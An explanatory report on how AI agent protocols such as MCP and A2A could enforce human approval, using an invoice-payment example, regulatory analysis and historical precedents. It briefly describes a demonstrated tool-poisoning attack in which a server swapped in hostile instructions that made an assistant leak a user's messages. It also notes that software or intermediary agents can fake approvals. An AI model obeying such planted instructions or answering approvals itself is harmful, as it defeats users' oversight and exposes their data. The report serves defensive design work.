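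Anthropic has added its own label, `anthropic/requiresUserInteraction`, which comes close to what selective approval needs. When a server marks a tool with it, Claude Code in auto mode asks the user to approve each call instead of leaving the decision to the classifier, even if the user has saved a rule that allows the tool. In a mode that never shows prompts, Claude Code refuses the call. A payment company could use the label today to make Claude Code ask the bookkeeper before every payment. But the label isn't one of MCP's standard annotations, so an assistant from another company could ignore it. It also applies to the whole tool, so the company would have to offer separate tools for small and large payments to avoid a prompt for each $4.80 payment.

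The last row of the table also matters after the payment. Managed Agents record whether each call ran under a standing permission, waited for approval or went to an automatic reviewer. That would help an investigator tell whether someone approved the payment at the time or it ran under a permission granted earlier. But the record stays with Anthropic and the developer who built the agent, so the payment service never receives it.

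## Could the protocols require more human oversight than they do?

MCP and A2A could require more human oversight, but only some of the possible requirements would be enforceable. In the harshest assessment of the current rules, Kang and Diponegoro scored the governance of five protocols as they stood in June 2026. None scored above 2 out of 12, and all five got zero for escalation to a human.

### A score of zero for human escalation

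Kang and Diponegoro drew up a list of six functions from organisational theory, research on groups of agents, and rules such as the EU's AI Act. They gave each protocol two points for a function that its specification fully defined, one for a function it partly defined, and none for a function it left out. They didn't count features that developers could build on top of the protocol.

| Protocol | Score out of 12 | Source of the points |
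|---|---|---|
| MCP | 1 | Partial audit |
| A2A | 1 | Partial membership |
| ACP, from IBM | 2 | Partial membership and deliberation |
| Agent Network Protocol | 0 | None |
| ERC-8004, a proposal for registries of agents on the Ethereum blockchain | 2 | Partial membership and audit |

The scores are low mainly because the study is about groups of agents that make decisions together. In its example, five agents decide whether a system design meets compliance rules. They admit members, challenge one another's claims, vote, and record who disagreed. If their average confidence falls below 0.6, they send the decision to a vice-president. A bookkeeper who wants to confirm one $4,800 payment doesn't need her agents to vote. Only two of the six functions, human escalation and audit, matter much to her, so eight of the twelve points have little bearing on her case.

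The zeros for human escalation are also too low. Kang and Diponegoro define it as both the conditions for sending a decision to a person and the mechanism for doing so, and they give one point to a protocol that covers part of a function. MCP should earn that point because its elicitation feature supplies a mechanism, although they dismiss it as "user-input solicitation, not governance escalation". A2A should earn a point too. They found no mechanism in it for reaching a human authority, but they don't discuss its authorization-required state, for which the specification gives human approval as an example. With these corrections, MCP and A2A would each score 2.

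Some other details in the paper need correcting. It describes Sampling as a later addition to MCP, but the first release included it. IBM's ACP had been winding down since August 2025. MCP's only point depends partly on its sessions, which the July 2026 revision removed, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026).

Under the same revision, a server MUST now use the Model Context Protocol's multi round-trip format to question the user, but MCP has no rule about when to ask. That part of Kang and Diponegoro's finding holds up: neither MCP nor A2A specifies which actions need a person's decision or who that person should be.

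### Would a MUST mean anything?

The simplest way to require oversight would be to change SHOULD to MUST on the Model Context Protocol's tools page, so that a person must always be able to refuse a tool call. The main objection is that the payment service still couldn't tell whether anyone had been asked.

Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results* includes sample code for MCP's official Ruby software kit that shows how easily software could answer for a person. The client passes each of the server's questions to a function called `answer_for`, which a developer could write to show the bookkeeper a dialog or to return "accept" every time. Compliance with the principles in Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) is even harder to check, because users are expected to "explicitly consent to and understand" every operation, and no message can prove that the bookkeeper understood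 it.

This objection is correct about the messages, but it doesn't make a MUST useless. MCP already has requirements that the other side can't check, such as the rule that a client must let the user review her answers before it sends them. A buyer can write such a rule into a contract, and a tester can install the assistant and watch what it does. A MUST for human approval still wouldn't let the payment service reject an unapproved call. And if it made assistants ask about every call, it would produce many more prompts that people approve without reading.

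According to the minutes of the IETF's July meeting, Mark Nottingham, a co-editor of the current HTTP standard, asked in the chat why building a function into the protocol was better than managing it at the endpoints, the programs at either end of a connection. He was asking about a proposed layer for keeping track of long exchanges, not about human approval, but the question applies to both. Richard Barnes also thought tracking long exchanges looked like a job for applications. He pointed out that none of the established protocols he listed, including those for web pages and email, can pause and resume.

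Nottingham's question also applies to approval. The approval dialog appears at one endpoint, the assistant, and the assistant's maker can design a good one alone. But the payment service is another endpoint, owned by another company, and it can require approval only if both companies have agreed on how to request it and what evidence to accept. A protocol is useful for that agreement, but it can leave the dialog's design to the assistant's maker.

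### What the receiver can check

An oversight hook is a field, message or state in a protocol through which a person can see, approve, stop or later check what an agent does. Five kinds would help the bookkeeper:

| Hook | What the receiver can check | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Label for risk or reversibility | The label is there and in the right format | The label is true |
| "Awaiting approval" state | The other side reports that it has paused | It has really paused |
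| Signed approval, without which the service refuses the call | The key, the amount, the payee and the expiry time | The person understood the request |
| Stop or revoke message | It came from someone entitled to send it | The other agent obeyed it and passed it on |
| Audit record | Nobody has changed an entry since signing it | The entries were true and complete |

A label for reversibility would let the assistant display "You can't undo this" and ask the user before each call. But a hostile server could lie about reversibility, as it can with the existing risk labels in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). If a feature works only when a label is true, MCP's maintainers want developers to enforce it elsewhere, for example in the login system or the software that runs the tool.

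MCP lets servers attach extra fields to a tool, so a payment company could try out such a label now, as Anthropic has done with its own.

*Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2026) proposes more detailed labels. The owner of a service would mark the operations that need confirmation and give plain names to the inputs a person should check. Ordinary code, separate from the language model, would show the bookkeeper "Amount: $4,800" and "Account ending 4417". It would then build the request from the values she confirmed, so the model couldn't change the amount after she approved it.

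Rosenberg and Jennings call this a "100% guarantee that the system is doing what the user wants". That is too strong because she could confirm the details of a forged invoice. The payment service would also have to trust that the assistant ran the code. They argue that only the service's owner can decide which operations need confirmation, but her employer may want to approve payments that the owner considers routine.

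MCP Apps, an official extension, could improve what she sees. It lets a server supply an interactive screen that the host displays in a restricted frame, so the payment service could show the supplier's old and new account numbers side by side. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), actions started from this screen go through the same audit and consent path as a direct tool call. The host still controls the frame, so a click there doesn't prove that she approved the action.

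An assistant can check for itself whether a tool has changed since the user approved it. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes a demonstration in which a malicious server offered a harmless tool at installation, then switched to hostile instructions after the second use. Those instructions got the assistant to reveal the user's WhatsApp messages.

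If the assistant kept a hash of each approved tool's definition, it could detect a changed definition and ask the user to approve the tool again. A rule that assistants MUST do this wouldn't depend on the server operator's honesty, although the operator could still change what a tool does without changing its definition.

The protocols could add a separate state for tasks awaiting approval. MCP uses `input_required` for any question, and A2A uses its authorization-required state for missing credentials as well as approvals. With a separate state, the assistant's developer would know which questions the model must never answer, and the finance director's software could list an agent's tasks awaiting approval separately from those missing credentials.

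**Refusing a call.** Rosenberg and Jennings compare agents to people calling a bank. A caller can ask about opening hours without giving a name, has to identify herself to learn her balance, and may need a one-time code for a wire transfer. Under their proposal, a service would reject a request if the agent's token recorded too weak an identity check, and the agent would have to return to the user for a stronger one. A service could handle approval the same way, by refusing a payment and explaining what evidence it needs.

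**Stopping and revoking.** At the IETF meeting, supporters of the new protocol gave the example of a traveller telling her agent to "cancel the hotel, keep the flight". The cancellation has to reach the right company, perhaps several agents away. Pamela Dingle warned that sessions are easy to start but hard to revoke, especially if the agent is no longer available.

The payment service could check, just before it pays, whether the bookkeeper has withdrawn her approval, instead of relying on the agents in between to pass on her message. An agent that never received the message then couldn't use the old approval.

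After the payment, she would need a way to reverse it. Chan and colleagues, in their work on infrastructure for AI agents, propose tools called rollbacks for undoing an agent's actions. But *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that a rollback needs a safe state to return to, and for irreversible actions there may not be one. A 24-hour delay on payments to new accounts would be more reliable, because she could cancel before the money left.

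### An audit trail across companies

In May 2026, Mirja Kühlewind and Henk Birkholz proposed an IETF working group on linking the separate audit records that companies keep when their agents work together. Their draft charter divides an agent's activity into dealings with users, including approvals, and dealings with other systems, such as tool calls. The group would develop ways to link the two across companies.

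For the invoice, the linked record would show what the bookkeeper approved, which agent received her authority, what it passed on to the payment company, and which payment resulted. It would also show how the permissions changed along the way, since an agent may gain or lose authority in the middle of a job. The charter plans four kinds of output:

- an overall architecture
- standard formats for the records
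- additions to existing protocols such as HTTP and OAuth, so that messages can carry the information
- advice on security and privacy

The group would leave others to decide what companies must record, so a company could follow the standard and log very little unless a customer or a law required more.

Kang and Diponegoro's standard for audit is stricter, because it requires a log that reveals tampering. One common method is to include a hash of the previous entry in each new one. If the accounting firm later changed "account taken from email" to "account taken from contract", the hash in the next entry would no longer match. The firm could hide this by recalculating all the later hashes, so somebody else has to hold a copy of the latest one. Even then, the log can't reveal an event that the firm never recorded.

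An audit trail is therefore a weak substitute for approval, although knowing they could be found out may make companies more careful. The log would also contain suppliers' names, amounts and details of how staff work, so a standard that shared the full log with every company in the chain would create a privacy problem.

### Approval at a gateway

Chan and colleagues also propose "oversight layers", which monitor an agent and let a person intervene. Some companies already sell gateways that do something similar. Wang (2026), in *The Human Gate*, describes a gateway made by TrueFoundry, which published the article. With an approval policy on `pay_invoice`, it would work like this:

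1. The assistant sends the call, and the gateway holds it.
2. The gateway notifies the person who approves payments.
3. The assistant receives a result marked "pending".
4. The approver allows or refuses the payment.
5. If she allows it, the gateway releases the call to the payment service.

This avoids much of the verification problem, because the gateway collects the answer itself and the assistant can't fake an approval by writing "accept".

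One weakness of the design is that TrueFoundry reports the hold as a successful result with an extra field, because MCP has no standard "pending" result. An assistant that didn't recognise the field might tell the bookkeeper it had paid the invoice while the gateway was still holding the payment. MCP's Tasks extension could provide a standard way to report the delay to assistants that support it.

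An approval can also cover more than the approver expects. If she allows `pay_invoice` for an hour, the permission is limited to one requester, one server and one tool, but not to a particular amount or payee. The same assistant could then send $48,000 to someone else without another review. Wang recommends approving one call at a time when the action is irreversible or its details matter.

A gateway can't stop traffic that goes around it. The firm could ask the payment service to accept calls only from the gateway's address, but an assistant that paid through a website would still avoid the check. If the work passes to the accounting firm's agent, the accounting firm's gateway makes the decision, if that firm has one.

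### A stronger invoice payment

The hooks would work better together. In the invented design below, the bookkeeper's firm has registered her phone's public key with the payment service. Her assistant has passed the invoice to the accounting firm's agent, as in the earlier example.

1. The agent calls `pay_invoice`. The service finds that the account is new and refuses to pay without a signed approval.
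2. The service sends the details to the bookkeeper's phone. She sees the amount, the new account and the account her firm paid last time.
3. She approves, and her phone signs the approval.
4. The agent repeats the call with the approval attached.
5. The service checks the signature, compares every detail with the call, and confirms that she hasn't withdrawn her approval.
6. It makes the payment once, records the approval's ID so that nobody can reuse it, and sends her a signed receipt.

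The approval might contain:

```json
{ "approval_id": "ap-8830",
  "tool": "pay_invoice",
  "invoice": "2291",
  "amount": 4800, "currency": "USD",
  "account": "021000021-55504417",
  "approver": "bookkeeper-phone-1",
  "expires": "2026-12-03T16:10:00Z",
  "signature": "MEUCIQ..." }
```

The NSA's advice supports several of these choices. The agency recommends signing sensitive MCP messages, giving them expiry times, and protecting them against replay, in which an attacker resends an old message.

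The design also closes a gap in A2A, where any agent in a chain can answer a request for permission before it reaches the bookkeeper. Here the accounting firm's agent can pass on her approval but can't create one. It also can't replace "this bank account is new" with a vaguer message, because the payment service sends the details directly to her phone.

She can still approve a forged invoice if she overlooks the changed account number. The design also requires the firm to register a key and replace it when she loses her phone, and payments to new accounts have to wait when she is on holiday. A firm that pays hundreds of new suppliers a month would need a second approver or preset limits.

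MCP could have a corresponding rule that if a tool requires signed approval, the server MUST refuse any call without a valid approval. This gives the duty to the server, which can check the approval. The service or its customer would choose which tools need approval, so harmless searches could proceed without it. But the rule would not force a careless payment company to require approval for any of its tools.

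### Who could make a hook binding?

Conformance tests would suit this rule well. A test program could send `pay_invoice` with no approval, with an altered amount, with an expired approval, and with an approval the service had already accepted. A conforming server would refuse all four requests. None of these tests needs to establish whether anybody read a dialog, which removes much of the difficulty of testing human approval under MCP's procedures. Passing the tests would still be voluntary unless somebody made it a condition of doing business.

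A registry could impose that condition on the servers it lists. The NSA advises organisations to register the servers they have chosen and make them available internally, so an employer could leave out any payment server that failed the tests. A public registry would reach more people, but users could still install an unlisted server. Server registries also have no control over assistants.

Large buyers may have the most influence in the short term. The NSA's guidance criticises MCP products that don't record approvals properly, and trusted servers that gain new abilities without asking the user again. It calls for clearer specifications and better validation tools. The guidance is advice, but a defence contractor or bank could make it a purchasing requirement. The bookkeeper would benefit only if vendors then sold the same product to everyone, rather than limiting signed approvals to their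 most expensive plan.

A law could reach companies that ignore all three.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, override or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The Act can apply to companies outside the EU if they sell their systems there or if people in the EU use the systems' output.

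These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but have been postponed. The law firm Garrigues reports that the EU published an amendment on 24 July, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new schedule covers the part of the Act that includes Article 14. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the rules for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

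Even then, Article 14 probably won't cover the bookkeeper's assistant. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that process invoices and trigger payments, and identifies them as high-risk if they assess creditworthiness. Paying a supplier doesn't involve assessing credit. But an agent that screens job applicants is high-risk.

Suppose a recruiter's AI assistant asks another company's agent to rank 200 applicants, and that agent uses a third company's service to check their qualifications. Each provider could build a stop button for its own system, but stopping the recruiter's assistant may not stop the ranking agent, because A2A doesn't guarantee that a cancellation will succeed. The recruiter may also be unable to interpret the ranking if the agent's methods are private.

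Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act was designed for systems with clear boundaries and separate roles, which agents tend to lack. They also find a gap between the duties of the provider, which builds a system, and those of the deployer, which uses it. The provider must build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer. The deployer must monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it, but the Act doesn't clearly require it to adopt every measure the provider specifies. A provider could therefore recommend an approval step that the recruiting company never switches on.

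Gardhouse and colleagues also call the Act's assumptions about real-time oversight naive, because people may be unable to follow a fast agent or reverse what it has done. This is a stronger objection to supervising everything an agent does than to requiring approval before a few actions. If a service requires a signed human decision before rejecting an applicant, nobody has to follow the agent's reasoning in real time, though the person who signs still needs enough information to judge the case.

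Technical standards could connect Article 14 to the protocols. European standards bodies are drafting a set of them, including one that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Nannini and colleagues report that the bodies aimed to finish the set by the end of 2026. If the oversight standard specified approval, stop and audit messages that work across companies, providers of high-risk agents would have a legal reason to support them, whatever MCP's maintainers decided. Payment companies might adopt the same messages for convenience, but Article 14 wouldn't require them to ask the bookkeeper about the $4,800.

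## Is it still early enough to build safeguards in?

MCP's maintainers can still make major changes to the protocol, but products take much longer to adopt them. An optional approval feature could therefore be ready within months, while a rule meant to bind every assistant and payment service might take years to protect users.

### A breaking change after twenty months

In July 2026, twenty months after MCP's launch, the maintainers removed sessions and broke compatibility with every earlier revision. Lane (2026), in *MCP Went Stateless, and the Whole Network Shipped It in Three Days*, explains that a program that supports only the new revision can't communicate with one that supports only an old one. Developers have to support both or leave some programs unable to connect.

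The maintainers have also reversed smaller decisions quickly. They added batching, a way to send several requests together, in March 2025 and removed it three months later. In July 2026 they dropped an identifier that URL-mode elicitation had used for eight months.

They can also tighten rules about users. Earlier revisions recommended that a server question the user only while handling a request from her assistant. Model Context Protocol's announcement of the release candidate explains that this is now required, so a payment service may no longer send the bookkeeper an approval form when it isn't handling a request from her assistant.

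The July changes saved work for the companies that had to make them. Caitie McCaffrey, a Core Maintainer at Microsoft, told Arcade, a company that builds on MCP, that 40 to 50% of the protocol messages on Microsoft's servers were pure overhead. About 90% of uses didn't need the features that caused it. GitHub removed a database it had been reading on every request, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP*. A compulsory approval step would give these companies more to build and few savings, so their enthusiasm in July is weak evidence that they would accept one.

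A2A can still change, though it looks more settled since its stable 1.0 release in March. A later working draft has already changed what the protocol says about approvals, and extensions can add more. Kang and Diponegoro found four official example extensions in mid-2026, none of them about governance. They estimated that protocol extensions could narrow the gap significantly within six to twelve months, and warned that time was running out to propose designs before improvised ones became de facto standards. Their estimate is rough because they based it on how quickly a few earlier features had appeared.

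### The twelve-month rule

Model Context Protocol's maintainers say they don't intend breaking changes to be the norm. Under the protocol's new deprecation policy, a feature must stay deprecated for at least twelve months, counted from the release that first marks it as deprecated, before the Core Maintainers can remove it. They can shorten this minimum to ninety days if the feature has a security flaw that can't be fixed in place and that either is being exploited or has been the subject of a published official warning.

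Twelve months is a minimum, and the maintainers may leave a deprecated feature in place for much longer. The policy quotes one of the project's design principles, that removing something from the specification "is nearly impossible". It also records that large companies called indefinite support for old versions "corrosive tech debt".

Forkast, a news site, argues that the policy effectively locks in the July design for a year. That is true of removals, but the policy still allows new features. These can also move quickly as extensions, which now have their own version numbers and maintainers. In Model Context Protocol's index of proposals, an events extension dated 5 October 2026 was final by late November. An approval extension with a sponsor and working code might move as fast.

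Meanwhile, a growing number of people would notice a change to the protocol. ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). The foundation doesn't give the January number, so the increase may look large partly because that number was small, but a mistake in the protocol would affect far more people now than it would have a year ago.

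### Who has moved to the July revision

Large vendors added support within days. GitHub updated its server before the official release, and Cloudflare, Amazon and the official software kits for four programming languages offered support at launch. Anthropic was still rolling out support across its Claude products on release day.

Most other servers have been slower. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, took a random sample of 1,000 remote servers from MCP's official registry and contacted each one in October and again in November. They sent one request in the new format and one in the old, without logging in. Many servers demanded a login or didn't answer, and the rest replied as follows:

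| Protocol in the reply | 24 October | 24 November |
|---|---|---|
| Old only | 499 (80%) | 400 (73%) |
| Both | 98 (16%) | 123 (22%) |
| New only | 29 (5%) | 26 (5%) |
| Total that revealed a version | 626 | 549 |

Four months after the release, nearly three-quarters of the servers that revealed a version still showed only the old protocol. Part of the improvement since October came from old servers going offline. Of the 422 servers that showed only the old protocol in October and revealed a version both times, 27 (6.4%) had added the new one by November, and 16 of those were under a single web domain. Some of the 27 may have supported it already, because they had refused the new-format request in October. Excluding all servers that had refused that request, 10 of 386 (2.6%) had added the new protocol.

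If 6.4% of the remaining old-only servers added the new protocol each month, half would have it in about ten months. At 2.6% a month, that would take more than two years. One month of data is too little to establish a trend, but neither rate suggests that a new rule would reach most servers quickly.

The registry probably overstates the delay for users, since an abandoned hobby project counts as much in it as GitHub's server. If the busiest servers have moved to the new protocol, most tool calls may already be able to use it, but nobody seems to have published the share of calls that can.

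There is less evidence about clients. Tiwari (2026), in *Migrate to the MCP 2026-07-28 Spec*, reports that many clients still use 2025 software, including internal tools nobody has touched and desktop apps users never update. New clients can fall back to the old handshake, but old clients get an error from a server that supports only the new revision. Tiwari therefore advises developers to keep supporting both revisions. This is sensible for each developer, but it also helps the old protocol survive.

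An earlier change to MCP suggests that clients can also be slow to adopt changes. Wang and colleagues cite an August 2025 count in which only 95 of 341 clients supported a connection method MCP introduced that March.

### Why optional features are easier to add

The maintainers could add an optional field to tool calls for a signed approval. An assistant that supports the field could then attach the bookkeeper's signature to the $4,800 payment, and a payment service that doesn't recognise the field could ignore it and pay as before. Few people would have a reason to object, because existing systems would keep working.

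A rule requiring payment services to refuse any unsigned call would make every assistant with older software fail at its next invoice. The payment company would have to handle the complaints, and some customers might leave for a competitor that stays on the older revision. That competitor would still conform to the revision it uses, because a new rule binds only those who adopt the revision containing it. A MUST in next year's specification would therefore not affect the 400 servers in the November sample that haven't adopted this year's.

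If the approval extension is optional, the payment could go ahead without approval. Jones (2026) explains in *MCP Is Growing Up* that if one side lacks an extension, the connection can still work without that capability.

Elicitation, an optional feature since June 2025, already has this problem. In the November sample, 120 of the 523 servers that completed the old handshake (23%) answered with a protocol version from before that date. On that connection, those servers had no standard way to ask the bookkeeper a question, even if her assistant was ready to show it.

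A payment company can require approval without waiting for everyone else. The July revision defines a standard error for a client that lacks a feature the server needs, so the company could refuse payments from assistants that don't support elicitation. It alone would lose customers, though, unless its competitors did the same or a regulator required it.

Four earlier safeguards on the internet faced similar choices, and two of them took hold.

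### Cookies: a strict default that browsers ignored

A cookie is a small piece of text that a website stores in a browser and reads back on later visits. Netscape introduced cookies in 1994 so that sites could keep track of things like a shopping basket. But a page can also load an advertisement from another company's server, and that company can set its own cookie. If its advertisements appear on thousands of sites, it can track a reader across all of them.

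*HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Kristol and Montulli, 1997) was the IETF's first official cookie standard. It required browsers not to exchange cookies with third-party servers the user hadn't chosen to visit, though browsers could offer a setting to allow this if it was off by default.

The rule applied to browser makers, and Netscape and Microsoft supplied nearly all the browsers people used. The change would have taken them little programming, but it would have hurt advertising companies, which were starting to build their businesses on these cookies, and websites that depended on advertising. Kristol later described their objections in *HTTP Cookies: Standards, Privacy, and Politics* (2001). Netscape and Microsoft kept accepting third-party cookies by default in their browsers, and the IETF had no way to penalise them.

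The IETF kept a similar rule in a revised standard in 2000, with no more success. In 2011 it published a replacement by Adam Barth, *HTTP State Management Mechanism*, that described what browsers actually did and let them decide how to treat third-party cookies. Apple's Safari began blocking all such cookies by default in 2020. Google planned to remove them from Chrome, then abandoned the plan in 2024.

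This is an awkward precedent for early action. The standard arrived less than three years after cookies, addressed the right problem and set a clear default, but most people's browsers didn't follow that default for more than two decades.

### Do Not Track: a signal nobody had to obey

Do Not Track was an optional browser setting that added the line `DNT: 1` to each request a browser sent to a website, to signal that the user didn't want to be tracked. Firefox adopted it in 2011, other browsers followed, and the W3C set up a working group in 2011 to standardise it.

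Browser makers could easily add the line, but it relied on websites and advertisers to stop collecting data that earned them money, and no general law required them to. The working group spent years arguing about what counted as tracking.

In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry group, promised to honour the Do Not Track signal. Three months later Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send it by default. The alliance replied that its members didn't have to respect a signal that a browser maker had chosen for the user. That argument clearly served advertisers' interests, but it had some merit, since a default setting is poor evidence of what an individual wants. The alliance's position also meant that advertisers would tolerate the signal only while few people used it.

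Most websites ignored Do Not Track. The W3C closed the working group in January 2019, and the group's final document, *Tracking Preference Expression*, gives too little deployment and no sign of planned support as the reasons. Apple removed the setting from Safari that year because trackers could use the signal to help recognise a browser.

A very similar signal has since done better with a law behind it. California's privacy rules require businesses to treat the Global Privacy Control, another setting that browsers can send, as a request not to sell the user's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the state's claims, including one that it had ignored the signal.

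### HTTP/2: an optional rule that browsers enforced

HTTP is the protocol browsers use to request web pages, and HTTP/2 is a faster version that the IETF published in May 2015. In 2013, Mark Nottingham, who chaired the working group, proposed allowing HTTP/2 on the open web only over encrypted connections. The group couldn't agree on whether to make encryption compulsory, and *Hypertext Transfer Protocol Version 2*, the final standard by Belshe, Peon and Thomson, allows unencrypted use.

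The HTTP/2 standard made encryption optional, but Firefox, Chrome and the other major browsers supported the protocol only over encrypted connections. A website that wanted the faster protocol therefore had to encrypt its pages. Browser makers required encryption partly for security and partly because older network equipment often mangled unencrypted traffic that it didn't recognise.

Website owners had to obtain a certificate, install it and keep renewing it. The cost fell sharply in late 2015, when the non-profit Let's Encrypt began to issue certificates free and automatically. Let's Encrypt reported that 81% of page loads worldwide used encryption by February 2020, up from 58% in June 2017. HTTP/2 was only one cause of the increase. Chrome had also begun to label unencrypted pages "Not secure", and search engines favoured encrypted ones.

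Website owners who upgraded got faster sites, and the change didn't immediately break other sites, which kept their old, slower connections. An approval rule could likewise benefit services that adopt it, for example by protecting them from liability for disputed payments.

### Card payments: a rule that arrived late and worked

Europe imposed its safeguard on a payment system that people had used for years. The EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, requires "strong customer authentication" for most electronic payments that the payer starts. Detailed rules followed in 2018. The payer must prove her identity with at least two of three kinds of evidence: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a phone; and something she is, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the authentication code must also be tied to the exact amount and payee, so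 that changing either invalidates it. AP2's signed mandates work similarly.

Visa had already introduced a voluntary extra identity check for online card payments, known as 3-D Secure, in the early 2000s. Many shops avoided it because some customers gave up when they saw an unfamiliar password page.

The law put the main duty on banks and other payment providers. If the payer's provider doesn't require strong authentication, the payer generally isn't liable for an unauthorised payment unless she acted fraudulently. Banks had to build approval apps, shops had to update their checkouts, and both risked losing sales to failed or abandoned payments. The rules took effect in September 2019, but so many companies weren't ready that the European Banking Authority let national regulators delay enforcement for online card payments until the end of 2020. Britain delayed enforcement until March 2022.

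A joint report by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank in August 2024 found lower fraud rates for payments with strong authentication, especially card payments. Card fraud was about ten times as common when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where strong authentication may not be required. International payments are also riskier for other reasons, so the authentication rules don't account for the whole difference. The rules also do little against a fraudster who persuades the payer to approve the payment, as with a forged invoice.

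### What decided the four cases

| Safeguard | Who had to act | What they faced if they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Cookie default | Browser makers | Nothing |
| Do Not Track | Websites and advertisers | Nothing, in most places |
| Encryption with HTTP/2 | Website owners | No access to the faster protocol in browsers |
| Strong customer authentication | Banks and other payment providers, then shops | Refused payments, liability and action by regulators |

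Whether a standard made a safeguard mandatory explains very little about whether the safeguard spread. The cookie rule was mandatory and failed, while encryption was optional in HTTP/2 and became normal. The two safeguards that spread were backed by organizations that could refuse to deal with anyone who ignored them. Browser makers supported HTTP/2 only over encrypted connections, and banks declined many payments that lacked authentication.

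Timing explains less about whether safeguards succeed than the case for early design implies. The cookie default was the earliest of the four safeguards, relative to the technology it governed. Strong authentication was the latest, arriving about two decades after people began to pay by card online. Adding it so late did have drawbacks, because card payments remained less secure in the meantime and the change took five years from directive to general enforcement. Four cases can't establish a rule, and these four are famous partly because they failed or succeeded so clearly. But they are evidence against the idea that safeguards can only be built into the first version of a technology.

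Refusal also works only when the refusing side can check whether the other side has complied. A browser can tell whether a connection is encrypted, and a bank can verify a code from a customer's phone. A signed approval can be checked in the same way. But outsiders can't verify an assistant's claim that it asked the bookkeeper, just as they can't verify a website's promise to honor a Do Not Track request. MCP's recommendation to keep a human in the loop has the same weakness, because the other side can't tell whether it was followed.

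### Why agents may turn out differently

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft make the main general-purpose assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot), and all four have seats on the Agentic AI Foundation's board. If they agreed that their assistants would call a payment tool only if the service required a signed approval, payment companies would have a strong reason to require one. Much of the assistants' software also runs on the four companies' own servers, so they could change it for millions of users without waiting for them to install an update.

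Past protocol changes support part of this. Wang and colleagues cite research finding that a few large operators drove much of the early adoption of two newer internet protocols, TLS 1.3 and QUIC. With QUIC, people who managed their own servers took years to upgrade, and outdated draft versions remained in use for up to four years.

But a small number of companies can also block a safeguard, as Netscape and Microsoft did with cookies. Browser makers gave up little by insisting on encryption, but assistant makers compete partly on how much their agents can do without interruption, and Anthropic has already made fewer prompts the default. An agreement among the four to restrict what their products do might also raise questions under competition law.

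Agents also have more ways around a rule. A shopper in 1997 had to use a browser, but an assistant that runs into a strict payment tool can try the supplier's website or a command-line program instead. Software also encrypts every page automatically, whereas the value of an approval depends on how carefully a person reviews the request.

Payment providers need a licence, so European regulators knew whom to inspect for strong authentication and could punish those that didn't comply. Most agent tools are not licensed, and anyone can publish an MCP server that deletes files or sends contracts. The European example is therefore encouraging for the $4,800 payment, but much less so for the rest of what agents do.

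### The danger of settling the rules too soon

If MCP's first version had required a dialog before every tool call, every conforming assistant would now show the bookkeeper many routine prompts of the kind that Anthropic's testers handled badly. A product that combined automatic checks with a few well-explained prompts might protect her better, but it would break the rule.

The deprecation policy would make such a mistake hard to undo. Maintainers removed batching after three months, but under the new policy a similar reversal would take at least a year. The ninety-day exception probably wouldn't help, because it covers security flaws with a published warning or known attacks, and people's tendency to click "approve" when tired is unlikely to qualify.

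Europe's payment rules show the same problem in law. The 2018 rules require the two pieces of evidence to come from different categories, so two things the payer owns don't count. In 2023 the European Commission proposed dropping that condition as long as the two are independent. The rules also set fixed amounts, such as a €30 limit on remote payments that can skip the check. The EU has to amend its legislation to change that limit, while a company can change one in its own software in an afternoon.

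If MCP required approvals that most assistants skipped, developers might also take its other requirements less seriously. Similarly, the official cookie standard described a default that the main browsers didn't follow for fourteen years, and developers learned to copy the browsers instead of following the standard.

Waiting is also risky. Developers are already building incompatible ways to carry approvals over A2A, and Anthropic has its own label for MCP tools that need a person's involvement. One of these designs could become the de facto standard before anyone has compared it with the others.

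The format of an approval record seems ready to standardise, because payment companies have worked out most of what it needs. Much less is known about when to ask, whom to ask and how to keep that person attentive, so a specification that fixed those answers today would rest mostly on guesses. An extension could define the record and let each service choose which actions need one. A payment company could then start by requiring approval for every new account and, if its customers stopped reading the requests, change the threshold without asking MCP's maintainers to change the protocol.
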